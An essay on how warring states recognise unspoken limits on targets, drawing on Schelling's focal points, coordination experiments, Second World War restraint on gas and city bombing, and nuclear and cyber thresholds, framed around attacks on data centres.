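# Recognisable limits on targets in war and in attacks on AI infrastructure

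## How enemies recognise a limit without agreeing on it

A limited war is one in which at least one side leaves some of its force unused. It may spare the enemy's capital, halt its troops at a border or keep a whole class of weapon in storage. A limit is a line of this sort that an attacker sets for its own conduct. Some limits only save lives or money. Others are also meant to encourage the enemy to hold back in return. That requires legible restraint, which the other side can see and correctly interpret as deliberate.

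Governments at war seldom negotiate such limits, because communication channels close, neither side trusts the other's word, and an offer to talk can look like weakness. The limits that still appear come from tacit bargaining, in which the parties reach an understanding through their actions.

The older cases concern cities, borders, poison gas and nuclear weapons. A newer one concerns artificial intelligence, much of which runs in commercial data centres. These are privately owned buildings of servers whose operators sell computing to many customers, who may include armed forces. Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Some commercial data centres are in a third country, a state that is not one of the main adversaries but hosts something one of them uses. A theory from the 1950s can be used to consider whether two enemies could both recognise a limit on attacking these data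 centres.

That theory comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960). He first published its third chapter, on limits in war, as a journal article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957).

### Coordination without communication

Schelling begins with people who want the same thing, such as a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a place to meet. Each has to go to the spot they expect the other to pick, even if either would prefer to wait somewhere else. The lost-and-found counter may work if the store has only one. A focal point is an outcome that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. An option is salient if it stands out from the alternatives in a way both sides notice.

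Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a sample he admitted was unscientific. In one, a player names heads or tails and wins only if a partner names the same. Thirty-six people said heads and 6 said tails, so two members of that group would have matched about three times in four, against one in two by chance. In another, two people must meet in New York with no place or hour fixed. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, and Schelling suspected that this partly explained the choice of Grand Central. Uniqueness mattered as well as prominence. One of his maps showed many crossroads but only one house. Eleven players chose the house and so met each other, while the other four each chose a different crossroads.

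These puzzles resemble war only if players can still coordinate when they prefer different outcomes, so Schelling changed the prizes. If both players chose heads, one got $3 and the other $2. If both chose tails, the amounts were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 players who would get more from heads chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would get less. Random pairing would then produce a match about 58% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from coin tosses but well below the earlier figure. He also had two players each write down a claim to a shared $100. Both got what they claimed if the claims totalled no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Thirty-six of 40 people wrote $50.

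Fairness could explain that last result just as well as salience. Schelling's tax puzzle helps separate the two. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must cover a tax bill of $25 by each writing down a share, and if the shares fall short, each pays the full $25. Logically, this is again the division of a fixed sum, yet 7 of the 10 poorer players and 5 of the 6 richer ones settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits to the question, the extra facts obscured the proportional answer, and most people in both roles went back to the simpler even split.

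In the puzzle closest to war, two commanders oppose each other on a map with several roads and one river. Each wants as much ground as he can take without a fight, and sends his troops to a line without knowing the other's orders. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and also if the lines leave an appreciable gap, because the position is then unstable. About two thirds of the players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them avoided a clash.

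The river was clearly the best choice on the map, but if two thirds of the commanders on each side choose it, only about four in ten randomly matched pairs avoid war.

### Why the line has to differ in kind

Game theorists now describe focal points as a way of choosing between equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is the best reply to the others. Many situations have several equilibria, and players cannot choose between them by calculation alone. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one equilibrium can make everybody expect it, and then it is rational for everybody to act as expected.

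In his example, two people can each claim a thing or defer. If only one claims, that person gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both claim, each loses 1, and if both defer, each gets 0. When a convention marks the first person as owner, the second does best to defer, since claiming would mean getting −1 instead of 0. Without a convention, the symmetrical equilibrium has each of them claiming with probability 0.9. Claiming is then worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as deferring, so both expect to gain nothing. The convention therefore gives the entire gain to the first person but leaves the second no worse off than without it.

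Schelling's argument about limits adds the possibility of retreat. Within some range, each side would rather concede a little than have no agreement, and each knows this about the other. Each can therefore suspect that a harder push would move the other, so the bargaining can end only at a line from which neither expects the other to fall back. A negotiator who has demanded 60% and drops to 50% can dig in there, but if he drops to 49%, the other side has no reason to think he will stop at 49% rather than 48%. Troops who retreat to a river can make a stand for the same reason, and the army that pushes them there does not thereby show that it wants everything beyond. If the enemy demands further retreat, the commander at the river can ask "If not here, where?", which has no good answer because the open country behind him offers no obvious place to stop.

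Poison gas in the Second World War was Schelling's main example of a weapon that enemies left unused in this way. "No gas" needs no further terms, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. He listed possible rules: gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, only from vehicles or projectiles, or only after a warning. Some of these make sense, and some might have treated the two sides more evenly. But neither side could know which rule the other would think of, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit.

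From this he drew two conclusions. First, terms that enemies reach with little or no communication must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He applied this to atomic weapons, for which he saw no natural limit other than zero, and to American help for the French in Indochina, which consisted of material and not people. Second, the parties have to accept the limits that their situation makes recognisable, even if the only such line favours one side or is a nuisance to both. He thought that the water around Korea, the river along its northern border and the thirty-eighth parallel must have helped to fix the limits of the war there.

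Schelling wrote that the limits observed in the Korean War and the non-use of gas were more persuasive evidence that wars are likely to stay limited than his whole analysis, which at best helps people see where to look for the terms. He also gave reasons to expect that limits would be hard to establish. American willingness to answer a local attack with atomic weapons depended on Washington's confidence that such a war could be kept small, so Moscow had a motive to keep that confidence low by refusing all talk of rules. Retaliation can also make limits harder to recognise. A local attack defines a locality, but if the victim replies elsewhere and by other means, the first attacker has to guess the new boundaries before it can decide whether to respect them.

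### Limits, red lines and thresholds

A limit is a restriction that a government observes in its own conduct, such as not bombing the enemy's capital. A government draws a red line when it says it will respond to a particular action by the other side, for example by promising to retaliate for any bomb on its own capital. A threshold is a point at which one or both sides see the conflict as having changed in kind, whether or not anyone mentioned it beforehand.

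Cold War strategists tried to chart thresholds in advance. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, describe Herman Kahn's 1965 "escalation ladder", which has 44 rungs between a crisis that is mostly show and "central war". Two enemies are unlikely ever to see all 44 in the same places. Richard Smoke, whom they quote, treated escalation as a judgement under uncertainty, in which a government weighs its immediate advantage against a guess about how the enemy will escalate in return. Kilgour and Zagare set a stricter standard, calling a barrier a "saliency" only if both sides have complete and accurate information about whether anyone has crossed it and crossing it implies a substantial escalation.

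Real thresholds often fail that standard because only one side sees them. For example, an attacker might bomb a power station to cut power to an air base, without knowing that the enemy's leaders regard the capital's electricity as off limits. This is inadvertent escalation, in which the attacker does not know that the other side will see the act as crossing a threshold.

Schelling's argument already reveals a problem with using existing legal categories as shared lines. In the law of war, a military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Many buildings are dual-use objects, which serve both military and civilian users. A building can serve an army a little or a lot, so a category that sounds like a difference in kind may contain a difference in degree.

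Two sides may recognise the same limit and still not keep to it. In Kilgour and Zagare's model, a Challenger may start a conflict, and a Defender may concede, reply in kind or cross the line, after which the Challenger can escalate in turn. Both know exactly where the line is, and both prefer the status quo to a limited conflict and a limited conflict to an all-out one. If each also knows the other's preferences, limited conflict never occurs, because either the Challenger does not start a conflict or the Defender concedes at once. Limited conflict becomes possible when the Challenger is unsure whether the Defender will fight back at the lower level, guesses wrong, and then stops for fear that the Defender would match any escalation. The result does not cover a Challenger that prefers a small war to peace, as some states do. The model distinguishes being able to see a line from wanting to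 stay behind it, two conditions that occur together in Schelling's examples.

### Ten strikes or none

The first difficulty with limits of degree is getting accurate information about when they are crossed. Suppose an attacker resolves to make no more than ten strikes a month on some class of target, and makes exactly ten. The enemy counts craters and wreckage, and its count has a standard error of two. To avoid hasty accusations, it allows a margin of one and treats only a count above eleven as a breach. Eleven is half a standard error above the true number, so if the errors are normally distributed, a fully compliant attacker will appear to breach the limit in about 31% of months. Over six months, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.69⁶, or about 89%.

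The enemy could allow a wider margin, but to cut false alarms to 5% it would have to disregard every count up to about 13.3. An attacker that makes 13 strikes would then escape accusation more than half the time, and could work that out. Only more accurate counting reduces both false alarms and missed violations. The two sides would still need to agree on whether twenty missiles in one night count as one strike or twenty.

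With a cap of zero, the enemy needs no margin, because one confirmed strike is a breach. Confirming a strike can be hard, since somebody has to establish that the explosion was an attack, who launched it, and whether the attacker meant to hit what it hit. But these questions concern a single event, and neither side has to keep a running total that the other would accept. A limit of zero is also brittle, since one stray bomb breaks it. Schelling saw some strength in this brittleness, because enemies may respect a rule if they cannot count on finding a replacement in time to stop the war from widening.

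Seeing that a target still stands is only half of reading restraint. The enemy must also decide why it stands. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

odds of limited aims after = odds before × P(target spared | limited aims) ÷ P(target spared | unlimited aims)

Suppose an attacker with limited aims would certainly spare a target, and the enemy sees that it was spared. If an attacker with unlimited aims would also have spared it with probability 0.8, perhaps because it is out of range or not worth a missile, the odds that the attacker's aims are limited rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If that probability is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 10. An enemy who began by giving limited aims a 20% chance would move to 24% in the first case and 71% in the second.

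Repeating a weak signal does not necessarily strengthen it. Ten quiet nights would multiply the odds by about 9 if each were a separate test with a factor of 1.25. But a target that is out of range on the first night is probably out of range on the tenth, and then the enemy learns hardly more from ten nights than from one. The enemy learns much from restraint only if it knows that the attacker could have hit the target and would have gained by doing so. A well-known class of target that nobody would have bothered to attack is an easy limit to keep, and perhaps a usable place to stop, but sparing it reveals little about the attacker's aims.

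### The experimental objection

Schelling's samples were small and informal, and the strongest experimental challenge to him concerns the step from shared interests to opposed ones. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich, 2008) describes unpaid pilots in Chicago in which people imagined having to match a partner's choice between the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When a match at either building was worth $100 to each player, 90% chose the Sears Tower. The share fell to about 60% when a match there paid one player $101 and the other $100, with the amounts reversed at the AT&T Building. With a gap of $10, it was about half.

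The paid experiments used plainer labels. Each student in a class was paired with an anonymous classmate, chose X or Y, and received money only if the two choices matched. The *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”*, by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, reprints the instructions. They told both players that matching was in their interest and listed both players' payoffs beside each option, so the conflict was hard to overlook. The results below come from Crawford (2008), *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*. The last column gives the chance that a random pair would match, which would be 50% if players chose by tossing coins.

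| Payoffs for matching on X (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs for matching on Y (player 1, player 2) | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Partners failed to coordinate more often when their payoffs differed by ten cents than when they differed by five dollars. With a ten-cent gap, most players chose the option that paid their partner more. With a gap of a dollar or more, most chose the option that paid themselves more, so in both cases partners often chose different options.

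Crawford explains this with level-k thinking, a model in which people reason only a step or two ahead. X pays player 2 more, so player 1 might suppose that player 2 will choose it with probability 0.52. When the gap is ten cents, X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to player 1 and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, so player 1 gives way and chooses X. When the gap is a dollar, Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so player 1 holds out for Y. Player 2 reasons in the same way from the other side. Because both players are now thinking about the payoffs, neither treats X as the obvious answer any longer.

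This casts doubt on Schelling's second conclusion, that the disadvantaged side will submit to an unfair line because no other is available. His own game with $3 and $2 weakly supported that conclusion, but the paid version with $5 and $6, which has the same structure, is evidence against it.

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews later experiments in which arbitrary cues had more success. In a design from 2013, two players sit at opposite sides of a grid with two valuable discs on it. Each player states which discs he or she claims, and if both claim the same disc, both get nothing. When one disc lay closer to each player and the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three quarters of the players claimed the closer one. Pairs secured about 65% of the available money, against 49% when the positions favoured neither player. The figures were 51%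 and 46% with discs worth 8 and 3, and 37% and 35%, no real difference, with discs worth 10 and 1. So an arbitrary cue can settle a conflict when the problem looks like a division of property, as a boundary between armies does, but it helps less as the division becomes more unequal.

Disagreement over which outcome is better seems to hurt coordination more than inequality itself. Isoni and colleagues describe a game in which the same player earns more at either of two meeting places, so the players have no conflict over which to choose. Pairs agreed more often in that game than when each had a different favourite, though less often than with equal pay. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen tripled the payoffs in games like Crawford's and found no improvement where interests conflicted. This result doesn't support the hope that high stakes alone make people converge, though a few extra dollars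 are a poor proxy for the fear of general war.

Teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff gap was small. This is relevant to governments, which usually decide in groups. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing ran a three-option game with Indian and American players and made one option stand out. The Indians were more likely to follow this prompt when it pointed to an unequal division, while the Americans responded more strongly when it pointed to an equal one. Two enemies who grew up with different conventions may therefore each think a limit is obvious but have different limits in mind.

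The largest effect in the review comes from letting one player speak. In a game that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran in 1993, each player had a different favourite outcome, and pairs reached the first player's favourite 19% of the time. That rose to 96% when the first player could send a single non-binding message about what he or she intended to do and the other could not reply. Schelling had seen a similar effect in a small test, where 8 of 9 players went along when the other player proposed the letter R just before the rules cut off all talk. He concluded that negotiation to coordinate expectations need not be reciprocal. When both players could make and revise claims for 90 seconds, however, they cared first about claiming all the money available and then about equality, and the incidental cues only influenced who got the larger share of what was left to settle.

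A one-way message works in these games because the sender has no reason to depart from it once the other player believes it. Myerson contrasts two situations in which each side can be friendly or aggressive. In the first, each side gets 5 if both are friendly, and a side that turns on a friendly partner gets 4, so a promise of friendship is worth keeping. In the second, mutual friendliness gives each side 3 and betrayal gives the betrayer 5, so nobody should trust the promise. A government that announces a limit on its targets may be in either position, and its enemy cannot tell which from the announcement alone.

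## Poison gas and city bombing in the Second World War

When Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939, each promised not to use poison gas first. Each also promised to spare civilians and undefended cities from bombing as long as the other did the same. The limit on gas held until Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the limit on bombing cities failed within a year. Because the same two governments made both promises at about the same time, the two limits make a fairly good comparison.

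### The limit on gas

Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war but let them keep making and storing it. Britain and many other states reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, so the treaty in effect banned only first use. Italy ratified the treaty but still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

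Few governments relied on the treaty alone. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records that in October 1940 the British Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three armed services, asked for plans for "instant retaliation" in case Germany used gas against Britain. Germany later made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than any gas the Allies had. Both sides could have used gas for most of the war, so keeping it off the battlefield was a choice.

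Public warnings reinforced the promises. In early 1942 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, feared that Germany was about to use gas on the eastern front and asked Britain for help. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, announced in a broadcast that May that Britain would answer a gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on Germany. In June 1943 President Roosevelt declared that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate in kind if its enemies did. Both men set a red line for the enemy, and Roosevelt also announced a limit on his own side. Jeffrey Legro reports in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) that Churchill's pledge alarmed the Chiefs of Staff because they had no means of checking a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, so Britain might have had to start a gas war on the basis of an unverified claim.

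British leaders twice considered using gas first. In June 1940, when they expected a German invasion, General John Dill, the head of the army, suggested using it in defence. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* quotes the Director of Home Defence, who objected that Britain would give up the moral advantage of keeping its pledges for "a minor tactical surprise". He added that retaliation would be very serious on an overcrowded island. Churchill sided with Dill, but the invasion never came. Schelling later listed partial rules as possible alternatives to "no gas", and one of them allowed gas only to the defending side. The Director evidently did not expect Germany to notice or accept that distinction.

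Churchill again considered using gas in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and he expected long-range rockets to follow. On 6 July he asked for a study, made "in cold blood by sensible people", of whether to use it on Germany. Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) recounts that Churchill believed the Germans had held back only because they feared retaliation, and that he took their restraint as a reason to break the limit: "What is to their detriment is to our advantage."

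Churchill also thought gas should be used fully or not at all. "If we do it, let us do it one hundred per cent," he wrote in the same minute, which *Churchill's 'N'* (2006) quotes at length. The Chiefs of Staff reported on 26 July. They left morality out, as he had wanted, but still advised against gas because they thought starting a gas war would do the Allies more harm than good. According to Legro, the Royal Air Force (RAF) led the opposition because it did not want to give up bomb loads of high explosive and incendiaries, which it regarded as proven. Churchill replied that he was not convinced, but he gave way.

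### Bari and other accidents

On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed the port of Bari in Allied-held Italy and hit an American supply ship, the *John Harvey*. The ship carried 2,000 mustard gas bombs of 100 pounds each, which the Allies had brought to Italy in case Germany used gas first. Mustard spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and a toxic cloud drifted over the town. Legro puts the dead at about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them victims of the gas, though any civilian total is uncertain.

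Allied commanders imposed strict censorship and let doctors describe the injuries only in general terms. When it became clear that the secret would come out, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who jointly directed the British and American forces, prepared a statement. It acknowledged the accident, repeated that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy did so first, and said they were ready to retaliate.

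Legro contrasts this calm with Britain's reaction when German bombs fell on London in 1940. But at Bari the gas was the Allies' own, so they had no gas attack to avenge. The danger was that Germany would see a shipload of mustard gas as preparation for an attack, and the statement addressed that suspicion.

Incidents in which gas reached enemy troops are better tests. In September 1939 Polish soldiers used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. When the Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, refused. In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve of their soldiers had mustard wounds. The commanders decided that the evidence was not objective enough, conceded that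 the Soviets might have dropped one gas bomb, and did not pursue the matter.

At Anzio, Italy, in 1944, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions and sent gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that the release was an accident, and the German commander believed him. This account comes from a British propaganda official's later recollection, so it is less reliable than the others.

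The British were just as reluctant to acknowledge the use of gas. In 1940, after reports that Italy was preparing to use it in Ethiopia, the War Office ordered that any such attack not be publicised. In 1942 British officers had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but the army preferred to ignore it because a British response might have led to gas attacks on India.

In principle, a single use of gas could end a limit that allowed none, but in these cases commanders preserved the limit by declining to confirm a breach or by blaming it on someone junior. Mustard burns look different from shrapnel wounds, so victims could tell they had been gassed. The enemy government's intent was still open to interpretation, and officers who did not want a gas war chose to treat the breach as unintended.

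### From Rotterdam to the Blitz

The promise to spare cities was vaguer from the beginning. It did not specify which cities counted as defended, or how many civilian deaths were acceptable in an attack on a legitimate target. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily in September 1939, and historians still dispute whether the siege made the city a permissible target. Britain and Germany, however, observed the limit with each other through the winter.

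Germany invaded the Low Countries and France on 10 May 1940. That day some German bombers lost their way and bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. The German government blamed the Allies. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 850 people. The German command considered Rotterdam a defended city in its army's path and wanted to force the Dutch garrison to surrender. Negotiations were already under way when the aircraft arrived. Allied newspapers printed reports of 30,000 dead, and many people in Britain concluded that Germany bombed civilians to terrorise them.

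By then, British aircraft had bombed German towns. The RAF attacked Mönchengladbach, just west of the Rhine, on the night of 11 May, possibly by accident, and hit it again, together with Aachen, on the night of 14 May. The historian H. W. Koch suggests that the RAF's Bomber Command acted on its own authority, but Legro finds the evidence inconclusive. On 15 May the government approved attacks east of the Rhine, and nearly a hundred bombers set out that night for oil plants and railways in the Ruhr. Ministers had been debating such raids daily, so Rotterdam may have hastened the decision but cannot have been its only cause.

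The British meant these raids as the start of an air offensive against German industry, but Hitler seems not to have realised this. One of his generals later recalled that he put the bombing down to somebody panicking over the battle in France, or to the RAF acting without orders. Hitler ordered no reprisal, and his misreading probably helped to preserve the limit for another three months.

In August the German air force, the Luftwaffe, was attacking airfields, factories and ports in Britain, but Hitler had forbidden it to bomb London. On the night of 24 August twelve bombers looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London flew too far and dropped their bombs on the city. The bombs caused light damage and, by Legro's figures, killed four people. Hitler was furious and had the crews transferred to the infantry.

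Churchill could have inferred from the size of the raid that it was not the start of a campaign against London, since nobody would open one with twelve aircraft. The next day he called for retaliation, and about a hundred bombers left for Berlin. He may have been ready for an excuse rather than mistaken. On 20 July he had asked about bombing Berlin if Germany attacked London, and had given 1 September as a date to plan for. David Irving made the stronger claim that Churchill knew from intercepted messages that Hitler had banned bombing London, but nobody has corroborated it, and an English court later found that Irving had falsified historical evidence.

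Another theory is that Churchill wanted to provoke the Luftwaffe into attacking London instead of the RAF's fighter bases. Legro notes that direct evidence for this is sparse, and that the fighter force was in much worse condition two weeks after the decision than on the day it was made.

The crews over Berlin had orders to hit industrial targets, but cloud covered the city and their bombs scattered. More raids followed, which Hitler described as attacks on civilians. In a speech on 4 September he promised to wipe out British cities. Three days later the Luftwaffe began the Blitz, a bombing campaign against London and other cities that lasted until May 1941 and killed more than 40,000 civilians.

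Even then each side observed limits that the other could not see. On 14 September 1940 Hitler turned down a request from the Luftwaffe's chief of staff to bomb residential districts to cause panic, but he kept that option in reserve. People living beside the London docks could not have known this. Until December, British bombers generally had orders to attack particular industrial or military targets. Then, after a German raid had burned out the centre of Coventry, the RAF set out to burn out the centre of Mannheim.

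### What people on the ground could see

People being bombed cannot easily recognise a limit of "military targets only", because they see where the bombs land and not where the crews aimed. In August 1941 David Butt, a British civil servant, compared RAF crews' claims with 633 photographs taken from their aircraft. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, which had smoke and heavy defences, the figure was one in ten. German crews could follow radio beams and were often more accurate, although the twelve bombers over London missed by about twenty miles.

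A rough calculation shows how little anyone could infer from such bombing. Suppose that misses are normally distributed and that a third of bombs fall within five miles of the aiming point. The standard deviation is then about 5.6 miles in each direction, and only one bomb in 250 lands within half a mile of where the crew aimed. Now imagine a factory two miles from a city centre, and a bomb that falls exactly on the centre. This result is more likely if the crew aimed at the centre than if they aimed at the factory, but only by a factor of

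exp(2² ÷ (2 × 5.6²)) ≈ 1.07

By Bayes' rule, an observer who first put the chance that the centre was the target at 20% should raise it to 21%. More bombs would give the observer better evidence if each crew's error were independent of the others. But crews make the same error when they mistake the same river bend for their landmark or drop their bombs on a fire that an earlier aircraft started.

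An air force that sincerely tried to hit factories therefore caused much the same damage as one that attacked homes, and the side being bombed could not recognise the attacker's restraint from the damage. With such weak evidence, each government could believe what suited it, and the victims believed that their homes had been the target.

Inaccuracy is only part of the explanation. "No bombs on the capital" was almost as easy to recognise as "no gas", since Londoners knew at once that bombs had fallen on London, yet it broke after one accident while the limit on gas survived several.

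### Fear of retaliation and low military value

The simplest explanation for the difference is that each side feared the other's gas. Churchill thought this was true of Germany, and the Director of Home Defence clearly feared German gas attacks on Britain. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald (1996) accept that fear mattered but give two reasons why it cannot fully explain the difference. The United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and where, they argue, there was no threat of retaliation. Governments also had reason to fear incendiary raids and submarine attacks on shipping, but that fear did not prevent either.

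British planners concluded from tests of gas in December 1939 that they had "a potential weapon of great value". General Hermann Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, believed that surprise would give the attacker a clear advantage. Gas was bulky, depended on the wind and hindered an advancing army, but these drawbacks may not be enough to explain why it was held back.

The value of gas also changed during the war, because it was most useful for slowing a fast-moving enemy. It would have suited Britain in June 1940 and Germany in the summer of 1944. But both were then badly exposed to gas attack from the air, Britain because its cities were crowded and Germany because the Allies controlled its skies. Fear of such attacks and the limited usefulness of gas together explain the restraint better than either does alone.

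Price and Tannenwald add that armies were poorly prepared for gas warfare partly because law and public disgust had for decades kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. They think gas might well have come into ordinary use without this stigma.

### Legro's explanation

Legro (1995) argues in *Cooperation under Fire* that each armed service has an organisational culture, a set of beliefs and customs about the right way to fight, which influences its plans, the weapons it buys and the advice it gives. If a forbidden form of warfare fits that culture, the service treats an accidental violation by the enemy as an outrage that calls for a reply; otherwise, it plays the accident down.

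To test this, Legro compared three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrict before 1939: submarine attacks on civilian ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. All his cases come from one war, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain the results. He used archives and other records to establish what each service had prepared to do, then examined how it behaved when an incident threatened the limit.

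International rules required a submarine to provide for the safety of passengers and crew before sinking a merchant or passenger ship, and Hitler ordered his navy to obey them because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed 112 people. Its captain said that he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser zigzagging without lights, but the evening was clear, and the *Athenia* was lit and was not zigzagging. German submariners had trained to attack merchant shipping aggressively and learned the procedures for sparing ships only on the eve of war. Britain believed the sinking was intentional and adopted defensive measures. German submariners then cited those measures as grounds for dropping the rules, and Germany had largely dropped them by October.

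The Royal Navy, by contrast, prized battleships and had little interest in using submarines against merchant ships. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. The submarine surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was in fact carrying troops and would have been a lawful target.

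Legro finds the same pattern in bombing. The RAF had spent twenty years preparing to win wars by bombing an enemy's industry and morale. Hugh Trenchard, its long-serving chief, claimed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its physical damage by 20 to 1. The Luftwaffe trained mainly to support the army. So Germany ignored the raids of May 1940, while Britain treated the bombs of 24 August as a reason to escalate. Before the war, Churchill had doubted that bombing civilians could bring victory. Legro thinks RAF advice changed his mind and RAF planning left him few other ways to strike at Germany. Neither country's armed forces had a comparable advocate for gas. British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it, and German officers thought it would slow their armoured columns.

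Legro tests the theories against seven outcomes, two about gas, two about bombing and three about submarines. The culture theory predicts all seven. The traditional view that armed forces always push for escalation predicts three. Two other theories, one based on the confusion of battle and the other on fear of a surprise attack, predict two each. The result favours the culture theory, but Legro judged both the cultures and the outcomes himself, and the seven cases come from only two countries.

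Legro's explanation also does not rule out every alternative. After France fell, Britain had hardly any means of hitting Germany except bombers, and any air force in that position might have wanted to use them. Legro answers that Britain could have used the aircraft against the invasion fleet or in the war at sea. He also finds that officers disliked gas, but Price and Tannenwald's argument implies that the ban may have contributed to that dislike.

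His evidence weakens any version of Schelling's theory in which a clear line is enough to make a limit hold. The submarine rules were explicit, and both governments wanted them to hold, but they lasted barely a month. The limit on gas survived largely because few commanders on either side wanted to use it and those who did could not persuade the rest, not because one side saw goodwill in the other's restraint.

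Schelling's claim about where limits can form is harder to test with these cases, because it concerns which limits enemies can find when they cannot talk. Governments had written the gas and submarine rules into treaties and exchanged pledges on gas and bombing, so Legro asks who will keep limits that both sides already knew. The gas record still fits Schelling's claim reasonably well, since Britain and Germany never settled on a rule allowing limited use of gas.

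Culture alone also does not easily explain the later bombing of 1940. The Luftwaffe had the same training and traditions in September as in May, but Germany let the attacks on the Ruhr pass without a reprisal and answered the attacks on Berlin with the Blitz. By then Hitler had other reasons to change course, including Britain's refusal to make peace and the Luftwaffe's failure to defeat British fighters. Still, a capital stands out from other targets, unlike Mönchengladbach, and both governments reacted most strongly when their own capital was bombed.

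## Nuclear, conventional and cyber attack as separate categories

The limit on poison gas applied to a means of attack. Britain and Germany kept their gas in storage even while they burned each other's cities with incendiary bombs. Nuclear weapons and cyber attacks raise the same issue more clearly, because very different means can now do equal damage. An attacker can black out a town by bombing its substation, or by a cyber attack that uses malicious code to disrupt the computers controlling it. A victim who cares only about damage will treat the two attacks alike, but one who also cares about the means gives the attacker a limit to stay within.

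### Why "none" stands out

Schelling took up this problem in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, when American engineers were making nuclear weapons small enough for infantry. The Davy Crockett, which the US Army fielded in 1961, exploded with the force of 10 to 20 tons of TNT. The most powerful conventional bomb the United States has used in combat, dropped on Afghanistan in 2017, has a force of about 11 tons. Leaving radiation aside, a small nuclear weapon may do no more harm than a large conventional one, and some strategists concluded that it was just another kind of artillery.

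Schelling accepted most of the physics but thought it was irrelevant. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet border with Iran was much like the land a hundred miles south, but Soviet leaders would have seen a Western army crossing that border as a change in the whole war. They would have had to respond, even though no law obliged them to, because there was no other obvious stopping place beyond the border. Letting the crossing pass would have meant accepting that Soviet territory was open to a gradually expanding war. Schelling saw the same pattern in military aid. An economist can show that aircraft and infantry are interchangeable resources in a campaign, but a government that sends aircraft seems less involved than one that sends troops.

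In Schelling's view, limits of this kind are traditions, meaning expectations that both sides share. Bows and arrows also kill, but nobody bothers to ban them because everybody expects soldiers to use them when they are useful. With nuclear weapons, each side expects that the other may hold back even when a nuclear strike would help.

Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write down a rule for limiting nuclear weapons, choosing any restrictions they like on size, rate of use, targets or prior warning. They win a prize only if their rules match exactly. He predicted that simple, all-or-nothing rules would often match someone else's, and that more refined rules would rarely or never do so. He thought this would show only which rules two sides could find without talking, not that the simple rules were stable in war.

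A limit that rests on expectations can grow stronger or weaker depending on what governments do. Schelling thought that even a long discussion of a nuclear test ban would strengthen the tacit agreement against using nuclear weapons, while a programme to dig canals and harbours with "nuclear dynamite" would weaken it. A single use in war would weaken it most, because he found it hard to imagine the agreement having the same force in the next war. If the United States used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, he thought it would be fighting over the rules of later nuclear wars as well as the island, and the rules would probably matter more. China or the Soviet Union might reply with a nuclear weapon mainly to avoid accepting a submissive role.

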